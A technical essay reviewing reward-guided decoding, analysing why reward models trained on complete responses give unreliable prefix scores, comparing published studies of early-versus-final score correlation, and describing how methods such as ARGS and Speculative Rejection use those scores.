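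Greedy choice produces the highest reward and the lowest objective. It always selects A and then the completion that earns 3, which the reference model would write only one time in ten. This result is good if only reward matters, but not if the penalty was included because the reward model might be wrong, since a response that the reference model rarely writes may owe its high score to such an error. The original ARGS experiments mainly used the greedy version, so misleading prefix scores may not be the only reason for ARGS's failures.

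### Who writes the rest?

Even an exact value belongs to a particular continuation policy, the model assumed to finish the text. The reward of a finished response does not depend on who wrote it, but the value of a prefix does. Token A has the following mean final rewards under different policies:

- 0, if the reference model always takes its most probable token, because failure is more probable than success;
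- 0.6, if the reference model samples normally;
- 2.5, if the decoder samples the rest from π*, which raises the chance of success from 20% to 83%;
- 3, if the decoder always finds the best completion.

B's mean is 1 in every case, so A is the better token on average only when its chance of success exceeds one in three. Two people could measure these means perfectly and still recommend different tokens because they assumed different writers. "Writer" here means the model and its decoding settings, as the first two figures show. A length limit can also matter if it cuts off the ambitious solution before its answer.

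Chakraborty and colleagues criticise guidance by the reference model's mean on these grounds. They want to score a prefix by its value under the best possible policy. Nobody has that policy, so they use the average reward of completions written by a model already fine-tuned for the same reward or a related one. If that model sampled exactly from π*, A's value would be 2.5. This value reflects what steering can achieve, but it isn't the soft value. Using it in the sampling rule with the reference model's probabilities would select A 82% of the time instead of 64%.

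The soft value also subtracts a penalty for steering. Raising A's chance of success from 20% to 83% takes a divergence of 0.93 from the reference model, and subtracting this from the expected reward of 2.50 gives the soft value of 1.57. Zhou and colleagues show more generally that the soft value is the highest expected reward, net of the divergence penalty, that any policy can achieve from that point. This is why the formula accounts for later steering even though it averages only over the reference model's continuations. It does so correctly only if the later steering is accurate and uses the same β. A decoder that steers only the first few tokens, or whose later scores are poor, will not achieve the value that the formula gives.

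The value of a prefix depends on which model will finish it, since a capable model may recover from an opening that a weaker one would fail to complete. This also weakens one of the attractions of reward-guided decoding, that a single reward model can steer any number of language models. Small differences between models may not matter much in practice. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* reports that its scorer, which learned the values of one reference model, still improved the output of another without further training. Nikulkov points out that a scorer trained on a fixed dataset learns values for the continuations in that dataset, and that a language model's own continuations can drift away from these as it trains.

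## Why does training on complete responses leave prefix scores undetermined?

A decoder that aims at π* needs the soft value of every prefix, but ordinary reward-model training does not require the model to learn it. In their critique of tokenwise guidance, Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may give a prefix any score.

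### A loss without prefixes

For a pair in which annotators preferred A to B, the loss is −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). The training loss averages this over all pairs, so it depends only on the scores of complete responses. If a reward model has the lowest possible loss, changing its score for the prefix "Many people think" from 0.3 to −50 keeps the loss at that minimum, unless some response in the dataset consists of exactly those three words.

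Rashid and colleagues reach the result with a different argument. They write the score of a prefix as a running total of one reward per token, so a finished response's score is the sum of all its token rewards. Training fixes only that sum, and only up to a constant for each prompt, which the loss leaves free. Even if the sum is fixed at 2, a four-token response could have running totals of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, or 5, 1, 4 and 2, or 0, 0, 0 and 2.

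In the extreme case, a reward model returns 0 for every prefix. Greedy ARGS then picks the same tokens as ordinary greedy decoding, even though it computes ten scores per token, unless the end-of-sequence token is among the candidates. When it is, the reward's effect is arbitrary. With w = 1.5 and a finished score of 2, the reward multiplies the relative weight of stopping by e³, or about 20. Subtracting 4 from the score of every finished response to that prompt leaves the loss unchanged but makes the reward divide that weight by about 20.

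This case is fairly harmless, since the decoder mostly writes what it would have written anyway. But the theorem also allows a model that ranks prefixes in reverse order, giving high scores to openings that lead to bad responses. That model could still have excellent accuracy on finished pairs, so accuracy on finished pairs can't show whether a reward model's prefix scores are any good.

### What the theorem leaves open

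The lack of a loss term for prefixes isn't enough to show that their scores are arbitrary. The loss also has no term for finished responses outside the training set, yet the standard models that Nikulkov trained ranked most held-out pairs correctly. A neural network computes all its scores with the same weights, so they can't be set independently, and weights that fit many thousands of training pairs tend to fit similar new pairs too.

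Unlike held-out responses, prefixes may not resemble the training responses. More comparisons of finished responses would gradually determine the scores of finished responses, up to a constant for each prompt. But they would never add a term for a prefix to the training loss, so prefix scores depend on how the network generalises, however large the dataset is.

Trained networks do not behave like the extreme case. In the original ARGS experiments, prefix scores of 0 would have produced the same replies as greedy decoding, but ARGS earned a higher average reward. Rashid and colleagues also found higher rewards when they used ARGS to summarise Reddit posts. The summaries averaged a reward of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for top-k sampling without guidance, though some of that gap may come from choosing tokens greedily instead of sampling them. In English-to-German translation, ARGS scored 29.4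 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and greedy decoding scored 31.7, but the reported uncertainty of about 3.5 points either way is larger than the difference.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that reward models trained on full sequences are "not compatible with scoring partial sequences", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In their later paper on reducing the compute needed for guidance, they make a claim that is easier to defend, that such training "can lead to sub-optimal choices".

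This freedom matters in practice. Nikulkov trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point on the same data, one with the Bradley-Terry loss alone and one with extra terms that pull earlier outputs towards the final one. Their accuracy on finished pairs was almost identical, at 90.3% and 90.4%, but halfway through the responses the first model's accuracy was 52.0% and the second's was 74.3%.

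### When generalisation is likely

A reward model trained on whole responses is most likely to generalise to prefixes when the features annotators care about appear early and persist. A model that has learned to give low scores to finished replies containing insults will probably do the same for fragments containing them. Many short replies in the training data should also help, because a twenty-token fragment then resembles some of the training examples.

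It is less plausible when the score depends on the ending, as in a mathematics problem where only the final answer counts, or when the fragment is only a word or two long. A reward model may also have learned to give lower scores to answers that break off abruptly, which would bias ARGS towards stopping early.

A network can also generalise well and still give the wrong quantity. The most natural extension of its training is to score the Sydney opening as a finished answer, and the loss does not directly train it to predict the correction.

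### Where the score comes from

Most current reward models are causal transformers, like the language models they come from. At each token, the network computes an internal state from that token and the earlier ones. The final linear layer can turn any of these states into a number, so a 200-token response yields 200 outputs. The standard recipe uses only the last one, both during and after training.

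Training also adjusts the earlier states, because the final state depends on them. This makes them carry information useful for the final score, but it doesn't train them to produce a sensible score when the linear layer is applied to them directly. For example, an early state might encode that the reply has been rude in a form that only the computation at the final token converts into a lower score.

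Nikulkov's measurements fit this account. In the standard 8-billion-parameter model, the root-mean-square change in output from one token to the next was about 2.1 points. If two finished responses differed by that much, the higher-scoring one would have an 89% chance of being preferred. In the model with the extra loss terms, the root-mean-square change was about 0.5 points.

### With or without an end marker

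A researcher can score a prefix by feeding in the whole response and reading the output at the prefix's last token, or by submitting only the prefix. In a causal model, both methods give the same score because the state at a token can't depend on later text. Adding an end marker to the prefix usually changes the score.

With the marker, the text is a complete response that stops early, so the theorem no longer applies to it. Enough suitable comparisons would determine its score relative to other complete responses. But that score is the reward for stopping there, which equals the soft value of the end-of-sequence candidate, not the soft value of a prefix that the language model is about to continue.

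When a prefix is scored without an end marker, the theorem applies in full, provided that every training response ended with one, because the network never had to produce a score at an ordinary word during training. If the training responses had no end markers, a causal network can't distinguish "It is Sydney." as a whole reply from the same sentence at the start of a longer one, so it has to give both the same score. Training on short answers would push that score towards the value of the text as a finished reply.

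ARGS submits prefixes without a marker. Its published code, deeplearning-wisc's *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, appends each candidate token to the text and passes the result directly to the reward model. Nikulkov's test reads the output at the middle position, which is equivalent in a causal model.

The ARGS code also generates a fixed number of tokens, 128 by default, and does not stop when the language model picks an end marker. Some of the responses that Khanov and colleagues scored as finished may therefore have been prefixes too, cut off mid-sentence. Best-of-N has the same problem whenever a response reaches the length limit. In reinforcement learning, developers sometimes avoid this by scoring a response only if the language model has generated the end marker.

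End markers can also be added by accident. Mintlify's *reward trainer*, a documentation page for the toolkit that Nikulkov used, lists settings for the end-of-sequence token and for a chat template, the fixed format around each turn of a conversation. Chat templates commonly close the assistant's turn with a marker, so someone who formats a fragment in the usual way may mark it as finished. The same toolkit drops any training pair in which either text exceeds a length limit. A toolkit that shortened such texts instead would inadvertently train the reward model on some unfinished responses.

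### Reward models that read in both directions

Rashid and colleagues used reward models based on DeBERTa-v3 for their experiments on summaries and dialogue. DeBERTa-v3 is bidirectional, so each internal state depends on the text to its left and to its right. The score normally comes from a special token at the start.

| How the researcher obtains a score | Causal model | Bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
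| Read the output at a middle token of the whole response | Depends only on the prefix | Depends on later text too |
| Submit the prefix without an end marker | Same number as reading at the middle token | Depends only on the prefix |
| Submit the prefix with an end marker | Score for stopping there | Score for stopping there |

A researcher using DeBERTa therefore has to submit the truncated text. DeBERTa's standard tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also adds a separator at the end of every input. If Rashid and colleagues kept that default, their version of ARGS, unlike the original, scored each fragment in the format of a short finished response. A failure in one setting may therefore have a different cause from a failure in the other.

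Bidirectional models also can't reuse stored results from earlier tokens, the shortcut that makes ARGS practical. Each new token can change every internal state, so the model has to process the whole text again for every candidate. Rashid and colleagues estimate that ten DeBERTa scorings per token add only 47% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter language model. But their formula assumes each scoring processes only one token, which is realistic for a causal model with stored results but far too low for DeBERTa.

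### Training that does constrain prefixes

The theorem assumes that the loss covers only finished responses, but some reward models that people treat as ordinary are trained with a loss that also covers prefixes. ARGS may have used such models in its smaller experiments on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for which Khanov and colleagues trained their reward models with a toolkit called DeepSpeed-Chat. A Chinese-language guide to the toolkit's code, *DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)*, reproduces the loss, which compares the reward model's outputs for the two responses at every position from the first token where they differ, and averages the results. If two 100-token responses first differ at token 5, the pair supplies 96 comparisons, and 95 of them are between prefixes.

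If Khanov and colleagues used this version of the loss, those experiments don't show that a reward model trained only on complete responses can guide decoding. Their setup would be closer to the fix Rashid and colleagues later proposed, which explicitly trains on prefixes. This doubt doesn't apply to the main LLaMA experiments, which used a different toolkit, LMFlow.

Rashid and colleagues also apply their criticism too widely. They say that an earlier method by Deng and Raffel, like ARGS, learns only from preferences over full sequences. But elsewhere in the paper, they describe that method as training a new model with a tokenwise loss to reproduce the scores of a full-sequence model. A tokenwise loss constrains prefix scores, whatever its other faults.

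The term "outcome reward model" causes similar confusion. In work on mathematics, it often means a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution will reach the right answer. To train one, researchers generate many solutions and label every token of each solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier outputs a probability p at each token, and the loss at that token is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0.

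Suppose ten training solutions begin with the same prefix and three of them end correctly. If a verifier outputs p at the end of that prefix, its average loss there is −0.3 · log p − 0.7 · log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.3, the share of those solutions that succeed. This is the mean prefix value under the model that wrote the solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, most long prefixes occur only once in the data, so the verifier also has to generalise from other prefixes in the data.

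Verifiers and preference models both learn from judgements of the outcome alone, without labels for individual steps, but they differ in where the loss applies. Evidence that a verifier can rank half-finished solutions therefore doesn't show that a preference model whose loss covers only the final token can do the same.

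## How well do prefix scores predict the finished response?

Ordinary training doesn't teach a reward model to score prefixes, so how well a particular model generalises to them has to be measured. Some researchers take pairs of responses that annotators have compared, cut both short, and count how often the preferred one still gets the higher score. Others sample responses from a language model, score each one partway through and again at the end, and calculate the correlation between the two scores. The tests on pairs have given poor results, but most of the correlations look good.

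### Cutting preference pairs short

Xie and colleagues tested public reward models, from the small DeBERTa-v3-large to UltraRM-13B, on HH-RLHF. They measured the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs in which the first few tokens of the preferred response score higher than the same number of tokens from the rejected one. Random scores would give about 50%. The reward models reached 57% at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

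The 5-token figure is probably too low. Two replies to the same prompt can start with the same words, and identical prefixes get identical scores, which this measure counts as misses. If 10% of the pairs had the same first five tokens, 57% accuracy overall would mean 63% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

Xie and colleagues also showed the prefixes to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as stand-ins for human judges. Their verdicts matched the preference between the full responses in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50, again counting ties as misses. After five tokens, the reward models predicted the annotators' choice better than these two strong language models did from the same text. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers asked the judges which fragment was better, not which would lead to the better response.

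The reward models and the judges agreed in more than 65% of pairs at every length. This fits the idea that reward models score a fragment as it stands, but identical prefixes count as agreement, which accounts for some of the agreement at 5 tokens. The gap between the two scores in a pair grew with length. UltraRM-13B reached 63% of its largest gap after 15 tokens, while DeBERTa took 35 tokens to reach a similar share. Xie and colleagues interpret a larger gap as greater confidence. If so, the models became more confident without becoming much more accurate, since the agreement rate rose by only three percentage points between 5 and 50 tokens.

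Nikulkov tested whether standard reward models gave a higher score at the middle token of the preferred response than at the middle token of the rejected one.

| Starting model | Correct at the end | Correct at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% |
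| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% |

Five of the seven models did little better than chance after reading half of each response. The two largest were clearly better than chance, but their margin above 50% was less than a quarter of their margin on complete responses. With about 8,000 test pairs, sampling error is about one percentage point either way. Differences between training runs may add a little more, since a separate set of experiments with the same Llama model gives 53.4% for the standard version instead of 51.1%.

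The problem occurs on more than one dataset. Standard models trained and tested on HH-RLHF ranked 72.2% of pairs correctly at the end of the response and 53.3% at the middle. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the figures were 81.1% and 52.6%.

### Scores along a single response

Accuracy this low could mean that the middle scores contain almost no information, or that they contain some but vary so much from token to token that a single score doesn't reveal it.

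*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu et al., 2024) tracks a reward model's score sentence by sentence in answers by Llama-3-8B. In one of its two published examples, an answer explaining how to estimate a variance, the listed changes add up to a score of 6.2 after four sentences, 0.1 after the fifth, and 10.2 at the end. The fifth sentence ends "you can use the following formula:", so the answer would be incomplete if it stopped there, though it is a good point to continue from.

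One would expect that drop from a model that treats every fragment as a finished answer. But in the other example, about Python, the word "Example:" raised the score by 3.05, although it's an equally bad place to stop. Qiu and colleagues suggest reasons for many of the individual changes, such as a lack of context before some code, but they chose these reasons after seeing the scores.

Using best-of-N winners as the two examples also exaggerates the jump in score at the end, because a lucky final jump makes an answer more likely to win. In both answers, the largest increase comes at the last sentence, which breaks off in the middle.

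Even an exact forecast of the mean final reward would change as the text reveals more. Those changes would be unpredictable, because the forecast would already include any change that could be predicted. Successive changes would therefore be uncorrelated, and the average squared distance between an earlier forecast and the final one would equal the sum of the average squared changes between them. In Nikulkov's figures, the output of the standard 8-billion-parameter Qwen model changed by about 2.1 points per token. If those were changes in an exact forecast, spread evenly over a 200-token response, a typical earlier output would be about 21 points from the final one, but the measured distance was 3.3 points.

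So most of the change in the score from token to token cancels out, as noise would. A decoder that reads the score at only one token is affected by all of that noise because it does no averaging.

### Comparing early scores with final scores

Sun and colleagues give the best-known evidence that early scores are useful. They sampled 1,000 replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a prompt about hacking into a bank account and scored each after 256 tokens and at the end with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. The best reply, a refusal, scored 2.92 early and 8.19 at the end. Another reply, which began by describing how hackers work, scored −1.88 early and −0.50 at the end. Sun and colleagues call the correlation between the early and final scores substantial. Stopping every reply with an early score below 2.92 would have kept the best one and saved about 85.5% of the tokens, although nobody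 could have known that cutoff in advance.

They then repeated the comparison for 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing assistants, calculating a separate correlation for each. They plot the distribution of these correlations and describe them as positive, but don't give an average. The results are therefore good evidence that the relationship is positive, but only weak evidence of how strong it is.

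*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and the score of the full response. The team sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback instruction from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. Some responses had fewer than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, and they form a visible straight line in the paper's plot.

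Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) report the highest correlations in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. They generated responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts in blocks of 32 tokens and scored them with a DeBERTa model. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. They call this scorer a process reward model, but it was trained on human preferences, and elsewhere they describe it as a general-purpose reward model.

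The experiment limited replies to 128 tokens, so the first three blocks, which ended at token 96, covered at least three quarters of any reply. Replies that reached the limit ended there even if they were incomplete, so some of the "final" scores were also prefix scores. A correlation of 0.97 between scores at 96 and 128 tokens is therefore not very surprising.

Qiu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. For one AlpacaFarm prompt, they compared the score of each response's first third with the score of the full response, using a LLaMA-7B reward model published by the ARGS developers. They found "barely any correlation", and cutting the text at more natural boundaries helped only slightly. They conclude that the assumption behind an earlier version of Sun and colleagues' method doesn't hold. The two papers share two authors, Jiahao Qiu and Mengdi Wang. A result from a single prompt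 can't refute a correlation across 100 prompts, especially when the reward model and the amount of text scored also differ.

Qiu and colleagues also used an ordinary reward model to choose which partial responses to continue in a larger search. GPT-4 preferred the results to those of best-of-128 in 50.5% to 53.0% of cases, depending on the length limit, with a margin of error of about three points. The search did not clearly beat best-of-128, but the early scores may still have been useful. The search ends with responses that share many of their openings, so random early choices would probably have made it worse than best-of-128.

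### How much could any scorer predict?

Xie and colleagues compare their 60% with an ideal of 100%, which they derive from a property called score consistency. A reward model has this property if, whenever one finished response scores at least as high as another, each prefix of the first scores at least as high as the second's prefix of the same length. They prove that such a model can guide a decoder to the highest-scoring response.

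The earlier two-token example shows why the property is too strict. Token A leads to a reward of 3 or 0, and token B always leads to 1. The property requires A to score at least as high as B because 3 is more than 1, and B to score at least as high as A because 0 is less than 1. Their scores must therefore be equal, even though their soft values are 1.57 and 1. The agreement rate would count this tie as a miss, so a perfectly consistent reward model could fail the consistency test.

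The example also shows that a scorer with exact soft values can have low accuracy on pairs. It ranks A higher, but A's response gets the lower reward four times out of five when the reference model writes the ending. Accuracy on pairs is highest when a scorer picks the prefix whose response is more likely to get the higher reward, and that prefix may not have the higher soft value.

The correlation between prefix scores and final rewards also has an upper limit, because the same prefix can lead to responses with different rewards, and no scorer can predict that variation from the prefix. The limit is the square root of the share of variance in the final reward that the prefix explains. If quality accumulates evenly and independently through a response, the limit is 0.50 after a quarter of the text, 0.71 after half, and 0.87 after three quarters.

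Responses don't accumulate quality evenly. An early refusal may determine the quality of the whole response, and Wang and colleagues found that starting with fewer than ten tokens from a stronger model raised the reward of the finished response. In mathematics the ending can matter more. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose among four solutions to each problem. Accuracy averaged 64.4% across four benchmarks without selection and 66.2% when the model scored full solutions. When it scored only the first half of the steps, the average was 65.0%, about a third of the gain. This was a process reward model, so a lack of training on intermediate steps can't explain the smaller gain, though differences of about one point may be partly due to chance.

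The ceiling explains at most about 6 of the 19 points of accuracy that Nikulkov's standard model lost between the end and the middle of HH-RLHF responses. At the middle, the standard model was 53.3% accurate, but a model retrained with a loss that also covers prefixes reached 66.1%, so the text up to that point contained enough information for at least that accuracy. The standard model lost the other 13 points because it failed to use that information.

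### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Reward model | Early text | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven standard models | First half | Recorded preference | 48% to 60% correct |
| Public models, DeBERTa to UltraRM-13B | 5 or 50 tokens | Recorded preference | 57% or 60% correct |
| LLaMA-7B from the ARGS developers | First third | Own final score, one prompt | Barely any correlation |
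| Mistral-7B | 256 tokens in the main example | Own final score, prompt by prompt | Positive correlation |
| ArmoRM | 100 tokens | Own final score, all prompts together | Correlation of 0.81 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 32 or 96 tokens | Own final score | Correlation of 0.51 or 0.97 |

Part of the conflict is only a difference in units, since 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 aren't far apart, even though the first sounds like a failure and the second like a success. For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.31 means that the early and final scores rank two responses the same way 60% of the time, and a correlation of 0.81 means about 80%. Quamar and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two scores rank the same way minus the share that they rank differently. It was 0.42 after the first block, which, if there are no ties, means 71% agreement whatever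 the distribution.

The target of the prediction matters more. The tests on pairs check the early score against a recorded human preference, while the correlation tests check it against the same reward model's final score. Predicting the final score is easier because both scores share the model's biases. For example, if a reward model overrates cheerful openings, a cheerful opening raises both scores, which increases the correlation.

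A rough calculation shows how large this effect is. Suppose the early score agrees with the model's own final ranking in 71% of pairs, as with DeBERTa after 32 tokens, and the final ranking agrees with the annotators in 72.2%, as with Nikulkov's model on HH-RLHF. If the two kinds of error are independent, the early score matches the annotators in 0.71 × 0.722 + 0.29 × 0.278 of pairs, or 59%. Xie and colleagues found 60% at 50 tokens on the same dataset. The calculation combines different reward models, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows that their result and the first correlation of Quamar and colleagues needn't conflict and may describe much the same behaviour.

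The reward models in Nikulkov's main test still do poorly under the same calculation. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's final ranking matched the recorded preference in 90.3% of pairs, so disagreement between the two explains little of the model's low accuracy at the middle of the response. That accuracy was 52.0%, which implies that the model's ranking at the middle matched its final ranking only about 52% or 53% of the time.

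Using dataset pairs instead of samples from one language model can't easily explain the difference either. Two samples from the same model are probably more alike than two responses from different sources, so they should be harder to rank. But pooling prompts in the correlation tests can hide that difficulty. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, which can raise the pooled correlation but can't help a decoder choose between two continuations of the same prompt. If differences between prompts made up three quarters of the variance in both scores, a correlation of 0.2 within each prompt would become 0.8 overall.

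Wang and colleagues report a single correlation across all their responses, so this effect may account for much of their 0.81. The figures from Quamar and colleagues may have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues avoided it by calculating the correlation separately for each prompt, which makes their result more relevant to decoding despite the missing average.

The share of text already written explains some of the high numbers. It explains much of the 0.97, and complete responses under 100 tokens raise the 0.81. Sun and colleagues' results could also include many complete responses, since they note that Llama-3-8B-Instruct tends to write short ones. But Nikulkov's models were given half of each response and did worse than DeBERTa did with 32 tokens of at most 128, so the amount of text can't fully explain the results.

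The end marker is a more plausible explanation. Nikulkov read the output at an ordinary middle token, without a marker. The other studies passed shortened texts to public reward models, and the usual software may have added an end marker to some of those texts, as DeBERTa's standard tokenizer does. The models would then have scored them as short finished answers, which is closer to what they were trained to do.

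Nikulkov found that even retrained models' scores often jumped sharply at the end marker, so the marker clearly affects the score. A missing marker could also explain the weak correlation that Qiu and colleagues found, if they submitted their prefixes without one, as the ARGS code does. However, this remains a guess because none of these studies scored the same prefixes both with and without a marker.

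Finally, a result for one reward model is weak evidence about another. Nikulkov used the same data and loss for every standard model, yet accuracy halfway through the response was about 50% for the smaller ones and 60% for the two largest. The scores of the two largest also changed less from token to token, typically by about 1.3 and 1.0 points, compared with 2.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Size isn't a reliable guide across model families, because DeBERTa is far smaller than any of these models and gave some of the best results.

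How well prefix scores predict the finished response varies between reward models. Some give useful rankings after 50 or 100 tokens, at least for predicting their own final scores. Others do little better than chance halfway through the response when the score is read at an ordinary token without an end marker.

### One token apart

ARGS compares candidates that differ only in their last token, which is harder than any of these comparisons. None of these studies checks such a comparison against rollouts, the continuations that would show which token leads to the better response.

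The closest evidence is an example from Nikulkov with two answers listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers, one correct and one with 10 in place of 8. A standard model's score was noisy throughout the incorrect answer, while a retrained model's score fell sharply at the mistake. But one example can't show how often choosing by score would give the right token, and here the right token was obvious without rollouts.

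A reward model that compares prefixes of different responses well may not do as well on prefixes that differ by a single token, because the true differences are likely to be much smaller. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance in sampled candidates' scores fell by almost half from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. They attribute this to the language model becoming more certain, but it would also happen if the later candidates shared all their earlier blocks and differed only in the newest one. Candidates in ARGS share even more of their text, since they differ only in the last token.

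The noise may not shrink to match. If two candidate tokens had equal value but their scores differed by 2.1 points, the typical change per token in Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, ARGS with w = 1.5 would multiply one token's weight relative to the other's by about 23. But ARGS improved exam accuracy with a strong reward model in Lin and Zhang's experiments, so single-token scores can't always be this bad.

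### How to test a given reward model

A developer who wants to use a particular reward model in ARGS can directly measure how well its prefix scores predict the finished response. The test should use the same language model, sampling settings and reward weight as the planned system. The prefixes should come from text generated with ARGS, because steering may lead to text that the language model would rarely write alone.

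The most informative positions are those where the reward changes the choice of token. Suppose the language model alone would choose A, but ARGS chooses B. The developer generates eight rollouts after A and eight after B, runs them all to their natural end, and scores them. If the final scores of rollouts from the same prefix have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1, which is too large to judge a single position. When the differences are averaged over 1,000 positions from different responses, the part of the standard error that comes from the rollouts falls to about 0.03. This takes 16,000 rollouts, or at most about two million tokens if the rollouts average no more than 128 tokens each.

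A positive average difference means that the reward's choices tend to lead to higher final scores. This doesn't fully justify those choices, because B also had a lower probability under the language model. Under the target distribution π*, B gets more weight than A only if β times its advantage in soft value exceeds its deficit in log-probability. With β = 3 and a deficit of 1.0, B needs an advantage of more than about 0.33.

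Rollouts for all the candidates at a position, not just two, also show whether the prefix scores have the right scale. The developer plots differences in final reward between candidates against differences in prefix score and fits a straight line. A slope of 1 means a one-point advantage in prefix score predicts a one-point advantage in average final reward. A slope of 0.2 means the scores exaggerate the differences fivefold, so w should be about a fifth of what it would be with exact values. A slope near zero means the scores don't help predict which candidate will earn more reward, and a negative slope means they tend to favor the worse candidates. Having few rollouts per token makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it, because the random variation in the rollouts is independent of the prefix scores.

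Estimating soft values takes more rollouts because the soft value depends heavily on rare successes, which a small sample can miss. In the two-token example, eight rollouts after token A would contain no success about 17% of the time, and A's estimated soft value would then be 0 instead of 1.57. The problem is worse when β is large.

Several additions make the test more useful at little extra cost:

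- Scoring every candidate with and without an end marker would show whether the marker explains the conflict between the published results.
- Splitting the rollouts for each token into two halves gives a benchmark. If one half's averages barely predict the other's, the tokens hardly differ in value or the sample is too small, and a low correlation for the prefix scores proves little.
- Scoring the finished responses with a different reward model, or checking them against known answers, would show whether the chosen tokens lead to better text or only to text that the first reward model overrates.
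- Letting ARGS write some of the rollouts would show whether the preferred token changes when steering continues.

A separate test should compare the end-of-sequence token's score with the average final reward after each of the other candidates, because a reward model could rank all the ordinary tokens perfectly and still cause responses to end too early.

The results should also be broken down by position, because a reward model could be useless at the third token and reliable at the hundredth, and an average over all positions would hide the difference.

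## When can an unmodified reward model still be useful on unfinished text?

ARGS uses each prefix score to help choose the next token, and no later step checks that choice. A score too noisy for this may still be good enough to find the worst half of a thousand drafts, or to compare whole sentences. Speculative Rejection, CARDS and AdaSearch use ordinary reward models in these less demanding ways.

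### Discarding the weakest candidates

Sun and colleagues designed Speculative Rejection as a form of best-of-N that uses less compute. A GPU, the type of chip that runs these models, stores intermediate results for every token of every response it is generating, so its memory limits how many responses it can generate at once. In their tests, one GPU had room for 120 full responses. But best-of-120 leaves much of that memory empty while the responses are still short.

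Speculative Rejection fills the empty memory with extra candidates:

1. The language model starts far more responses than the GPU could finish, for example 5,000.
2. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores every response as it stands.
3. The method drops the lowest-scoring fraction, such as half, which frees memory for the rest.
4. The survivors grow until memory is nearly full again, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
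5. Once the survivors are complete, the method returns the one with the highest final score.

Dropping a smaller fraction of responses each time removes only the clearly bad ones. This keeps more candidates, which raises the final reward but takes slightly longer. If no responses are dropped, the method is the same as ordinary best-of-N.

With Llama-3-8B as the language model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one GPU in similar time. At 120 responses per GPU, N was between 1,920 and 3,840. The comparison may overstate the advantage of Speculative Rejection, because that method ran on purpose-built software while best-of-N ran on a general-purpose generation function. Sun and colleagues attribute part of one speedup to an inefficiency in that function.

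GPT-4-Turbo also compared the results with those of best-of-120, this time with ArmoRM as the reward model:

| Language model | Win rate of best-of-3840 | Win rate of Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

The 14-point gain in the middle row is hard to explain. Speculative Rejection always returns a response from its initial batch, so at best it finds the one that best-of-N would have picked from that batch. Best-of-N had already levelled off at about 60% by N = 480, and a somewhat larger pool is unlikely to add that much. GPT-4 may favour responses that are good from the start, or the two programs may have generated text differently. The small gain in the last row is easier to explain, since the instruction-tuned model writes short responses that leave time for fewer rounds of rejection.

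Sun and colleagues also replaced the reward model with the language model's own average log-probability per token, which is well defined for any prefix. With this score, Speculative Rejection beat best-of-3840 for two of the three language models and came very close for the third, while running 12 to 77 times faster. So the procedure works well when the early score is sound, and the remaining question is how much error in that score it can tolerate.

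### Why discarding tolerates more noise than steering

Speculative Rejection chooses its final response from complete ones, which the reward model was trained to score. An error in an early score can remove a good candidate, but it can't change the text of any response, because the language model writes every candidate unaided. Noisy scores therefore can't cause the incoherent writing that a large reward weight produced in ARGS.

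The comparisons are also easier. Two candidates may differ in hundreds of tokens instead of one, so the real differences are larger. The best response also only needs an early score above the cutoff, not the highest one.

A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose the early and final scores of 1,000 responses both follow bell curves. The chance that the eventual best response survives a single cut depends on the correlation between the two scores and on how many responses the cut keeps:

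| Correlation | Keep the top half | Keep the top eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 70% |
| 0.8 | Over 99% | 99% |

Even at a correlation of 0.3, where about 60% of pairs are ranked correctly, discarding the lower-scoring half of the responses would keep the eventual best one about five times in six.

Losing the best response wouldn't matter much either, because a large pool contains others nearly as good. If the early scores were pure noise, using them to discard half the responses would turn best-of-1000 into best-of-500. On the same bell curve, the winner's expected final score would fall from 3.24 to 3.04 standard deviations above the average. In ARGS, by contrast, pure noise would affect the choice of every token.

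### When it still discards the best response

The model above is built on the assumption that good responses tend to look good early, but some don't. Qiu and colleagues traced one answer that scored close to zero just before it introduced a formula but ended with a high score. A cut at that point might well have removed it. The opening about Sydney would be at similar risk. Repeated cuts increase the risk, and the first cut is based on the shortest prefixes.

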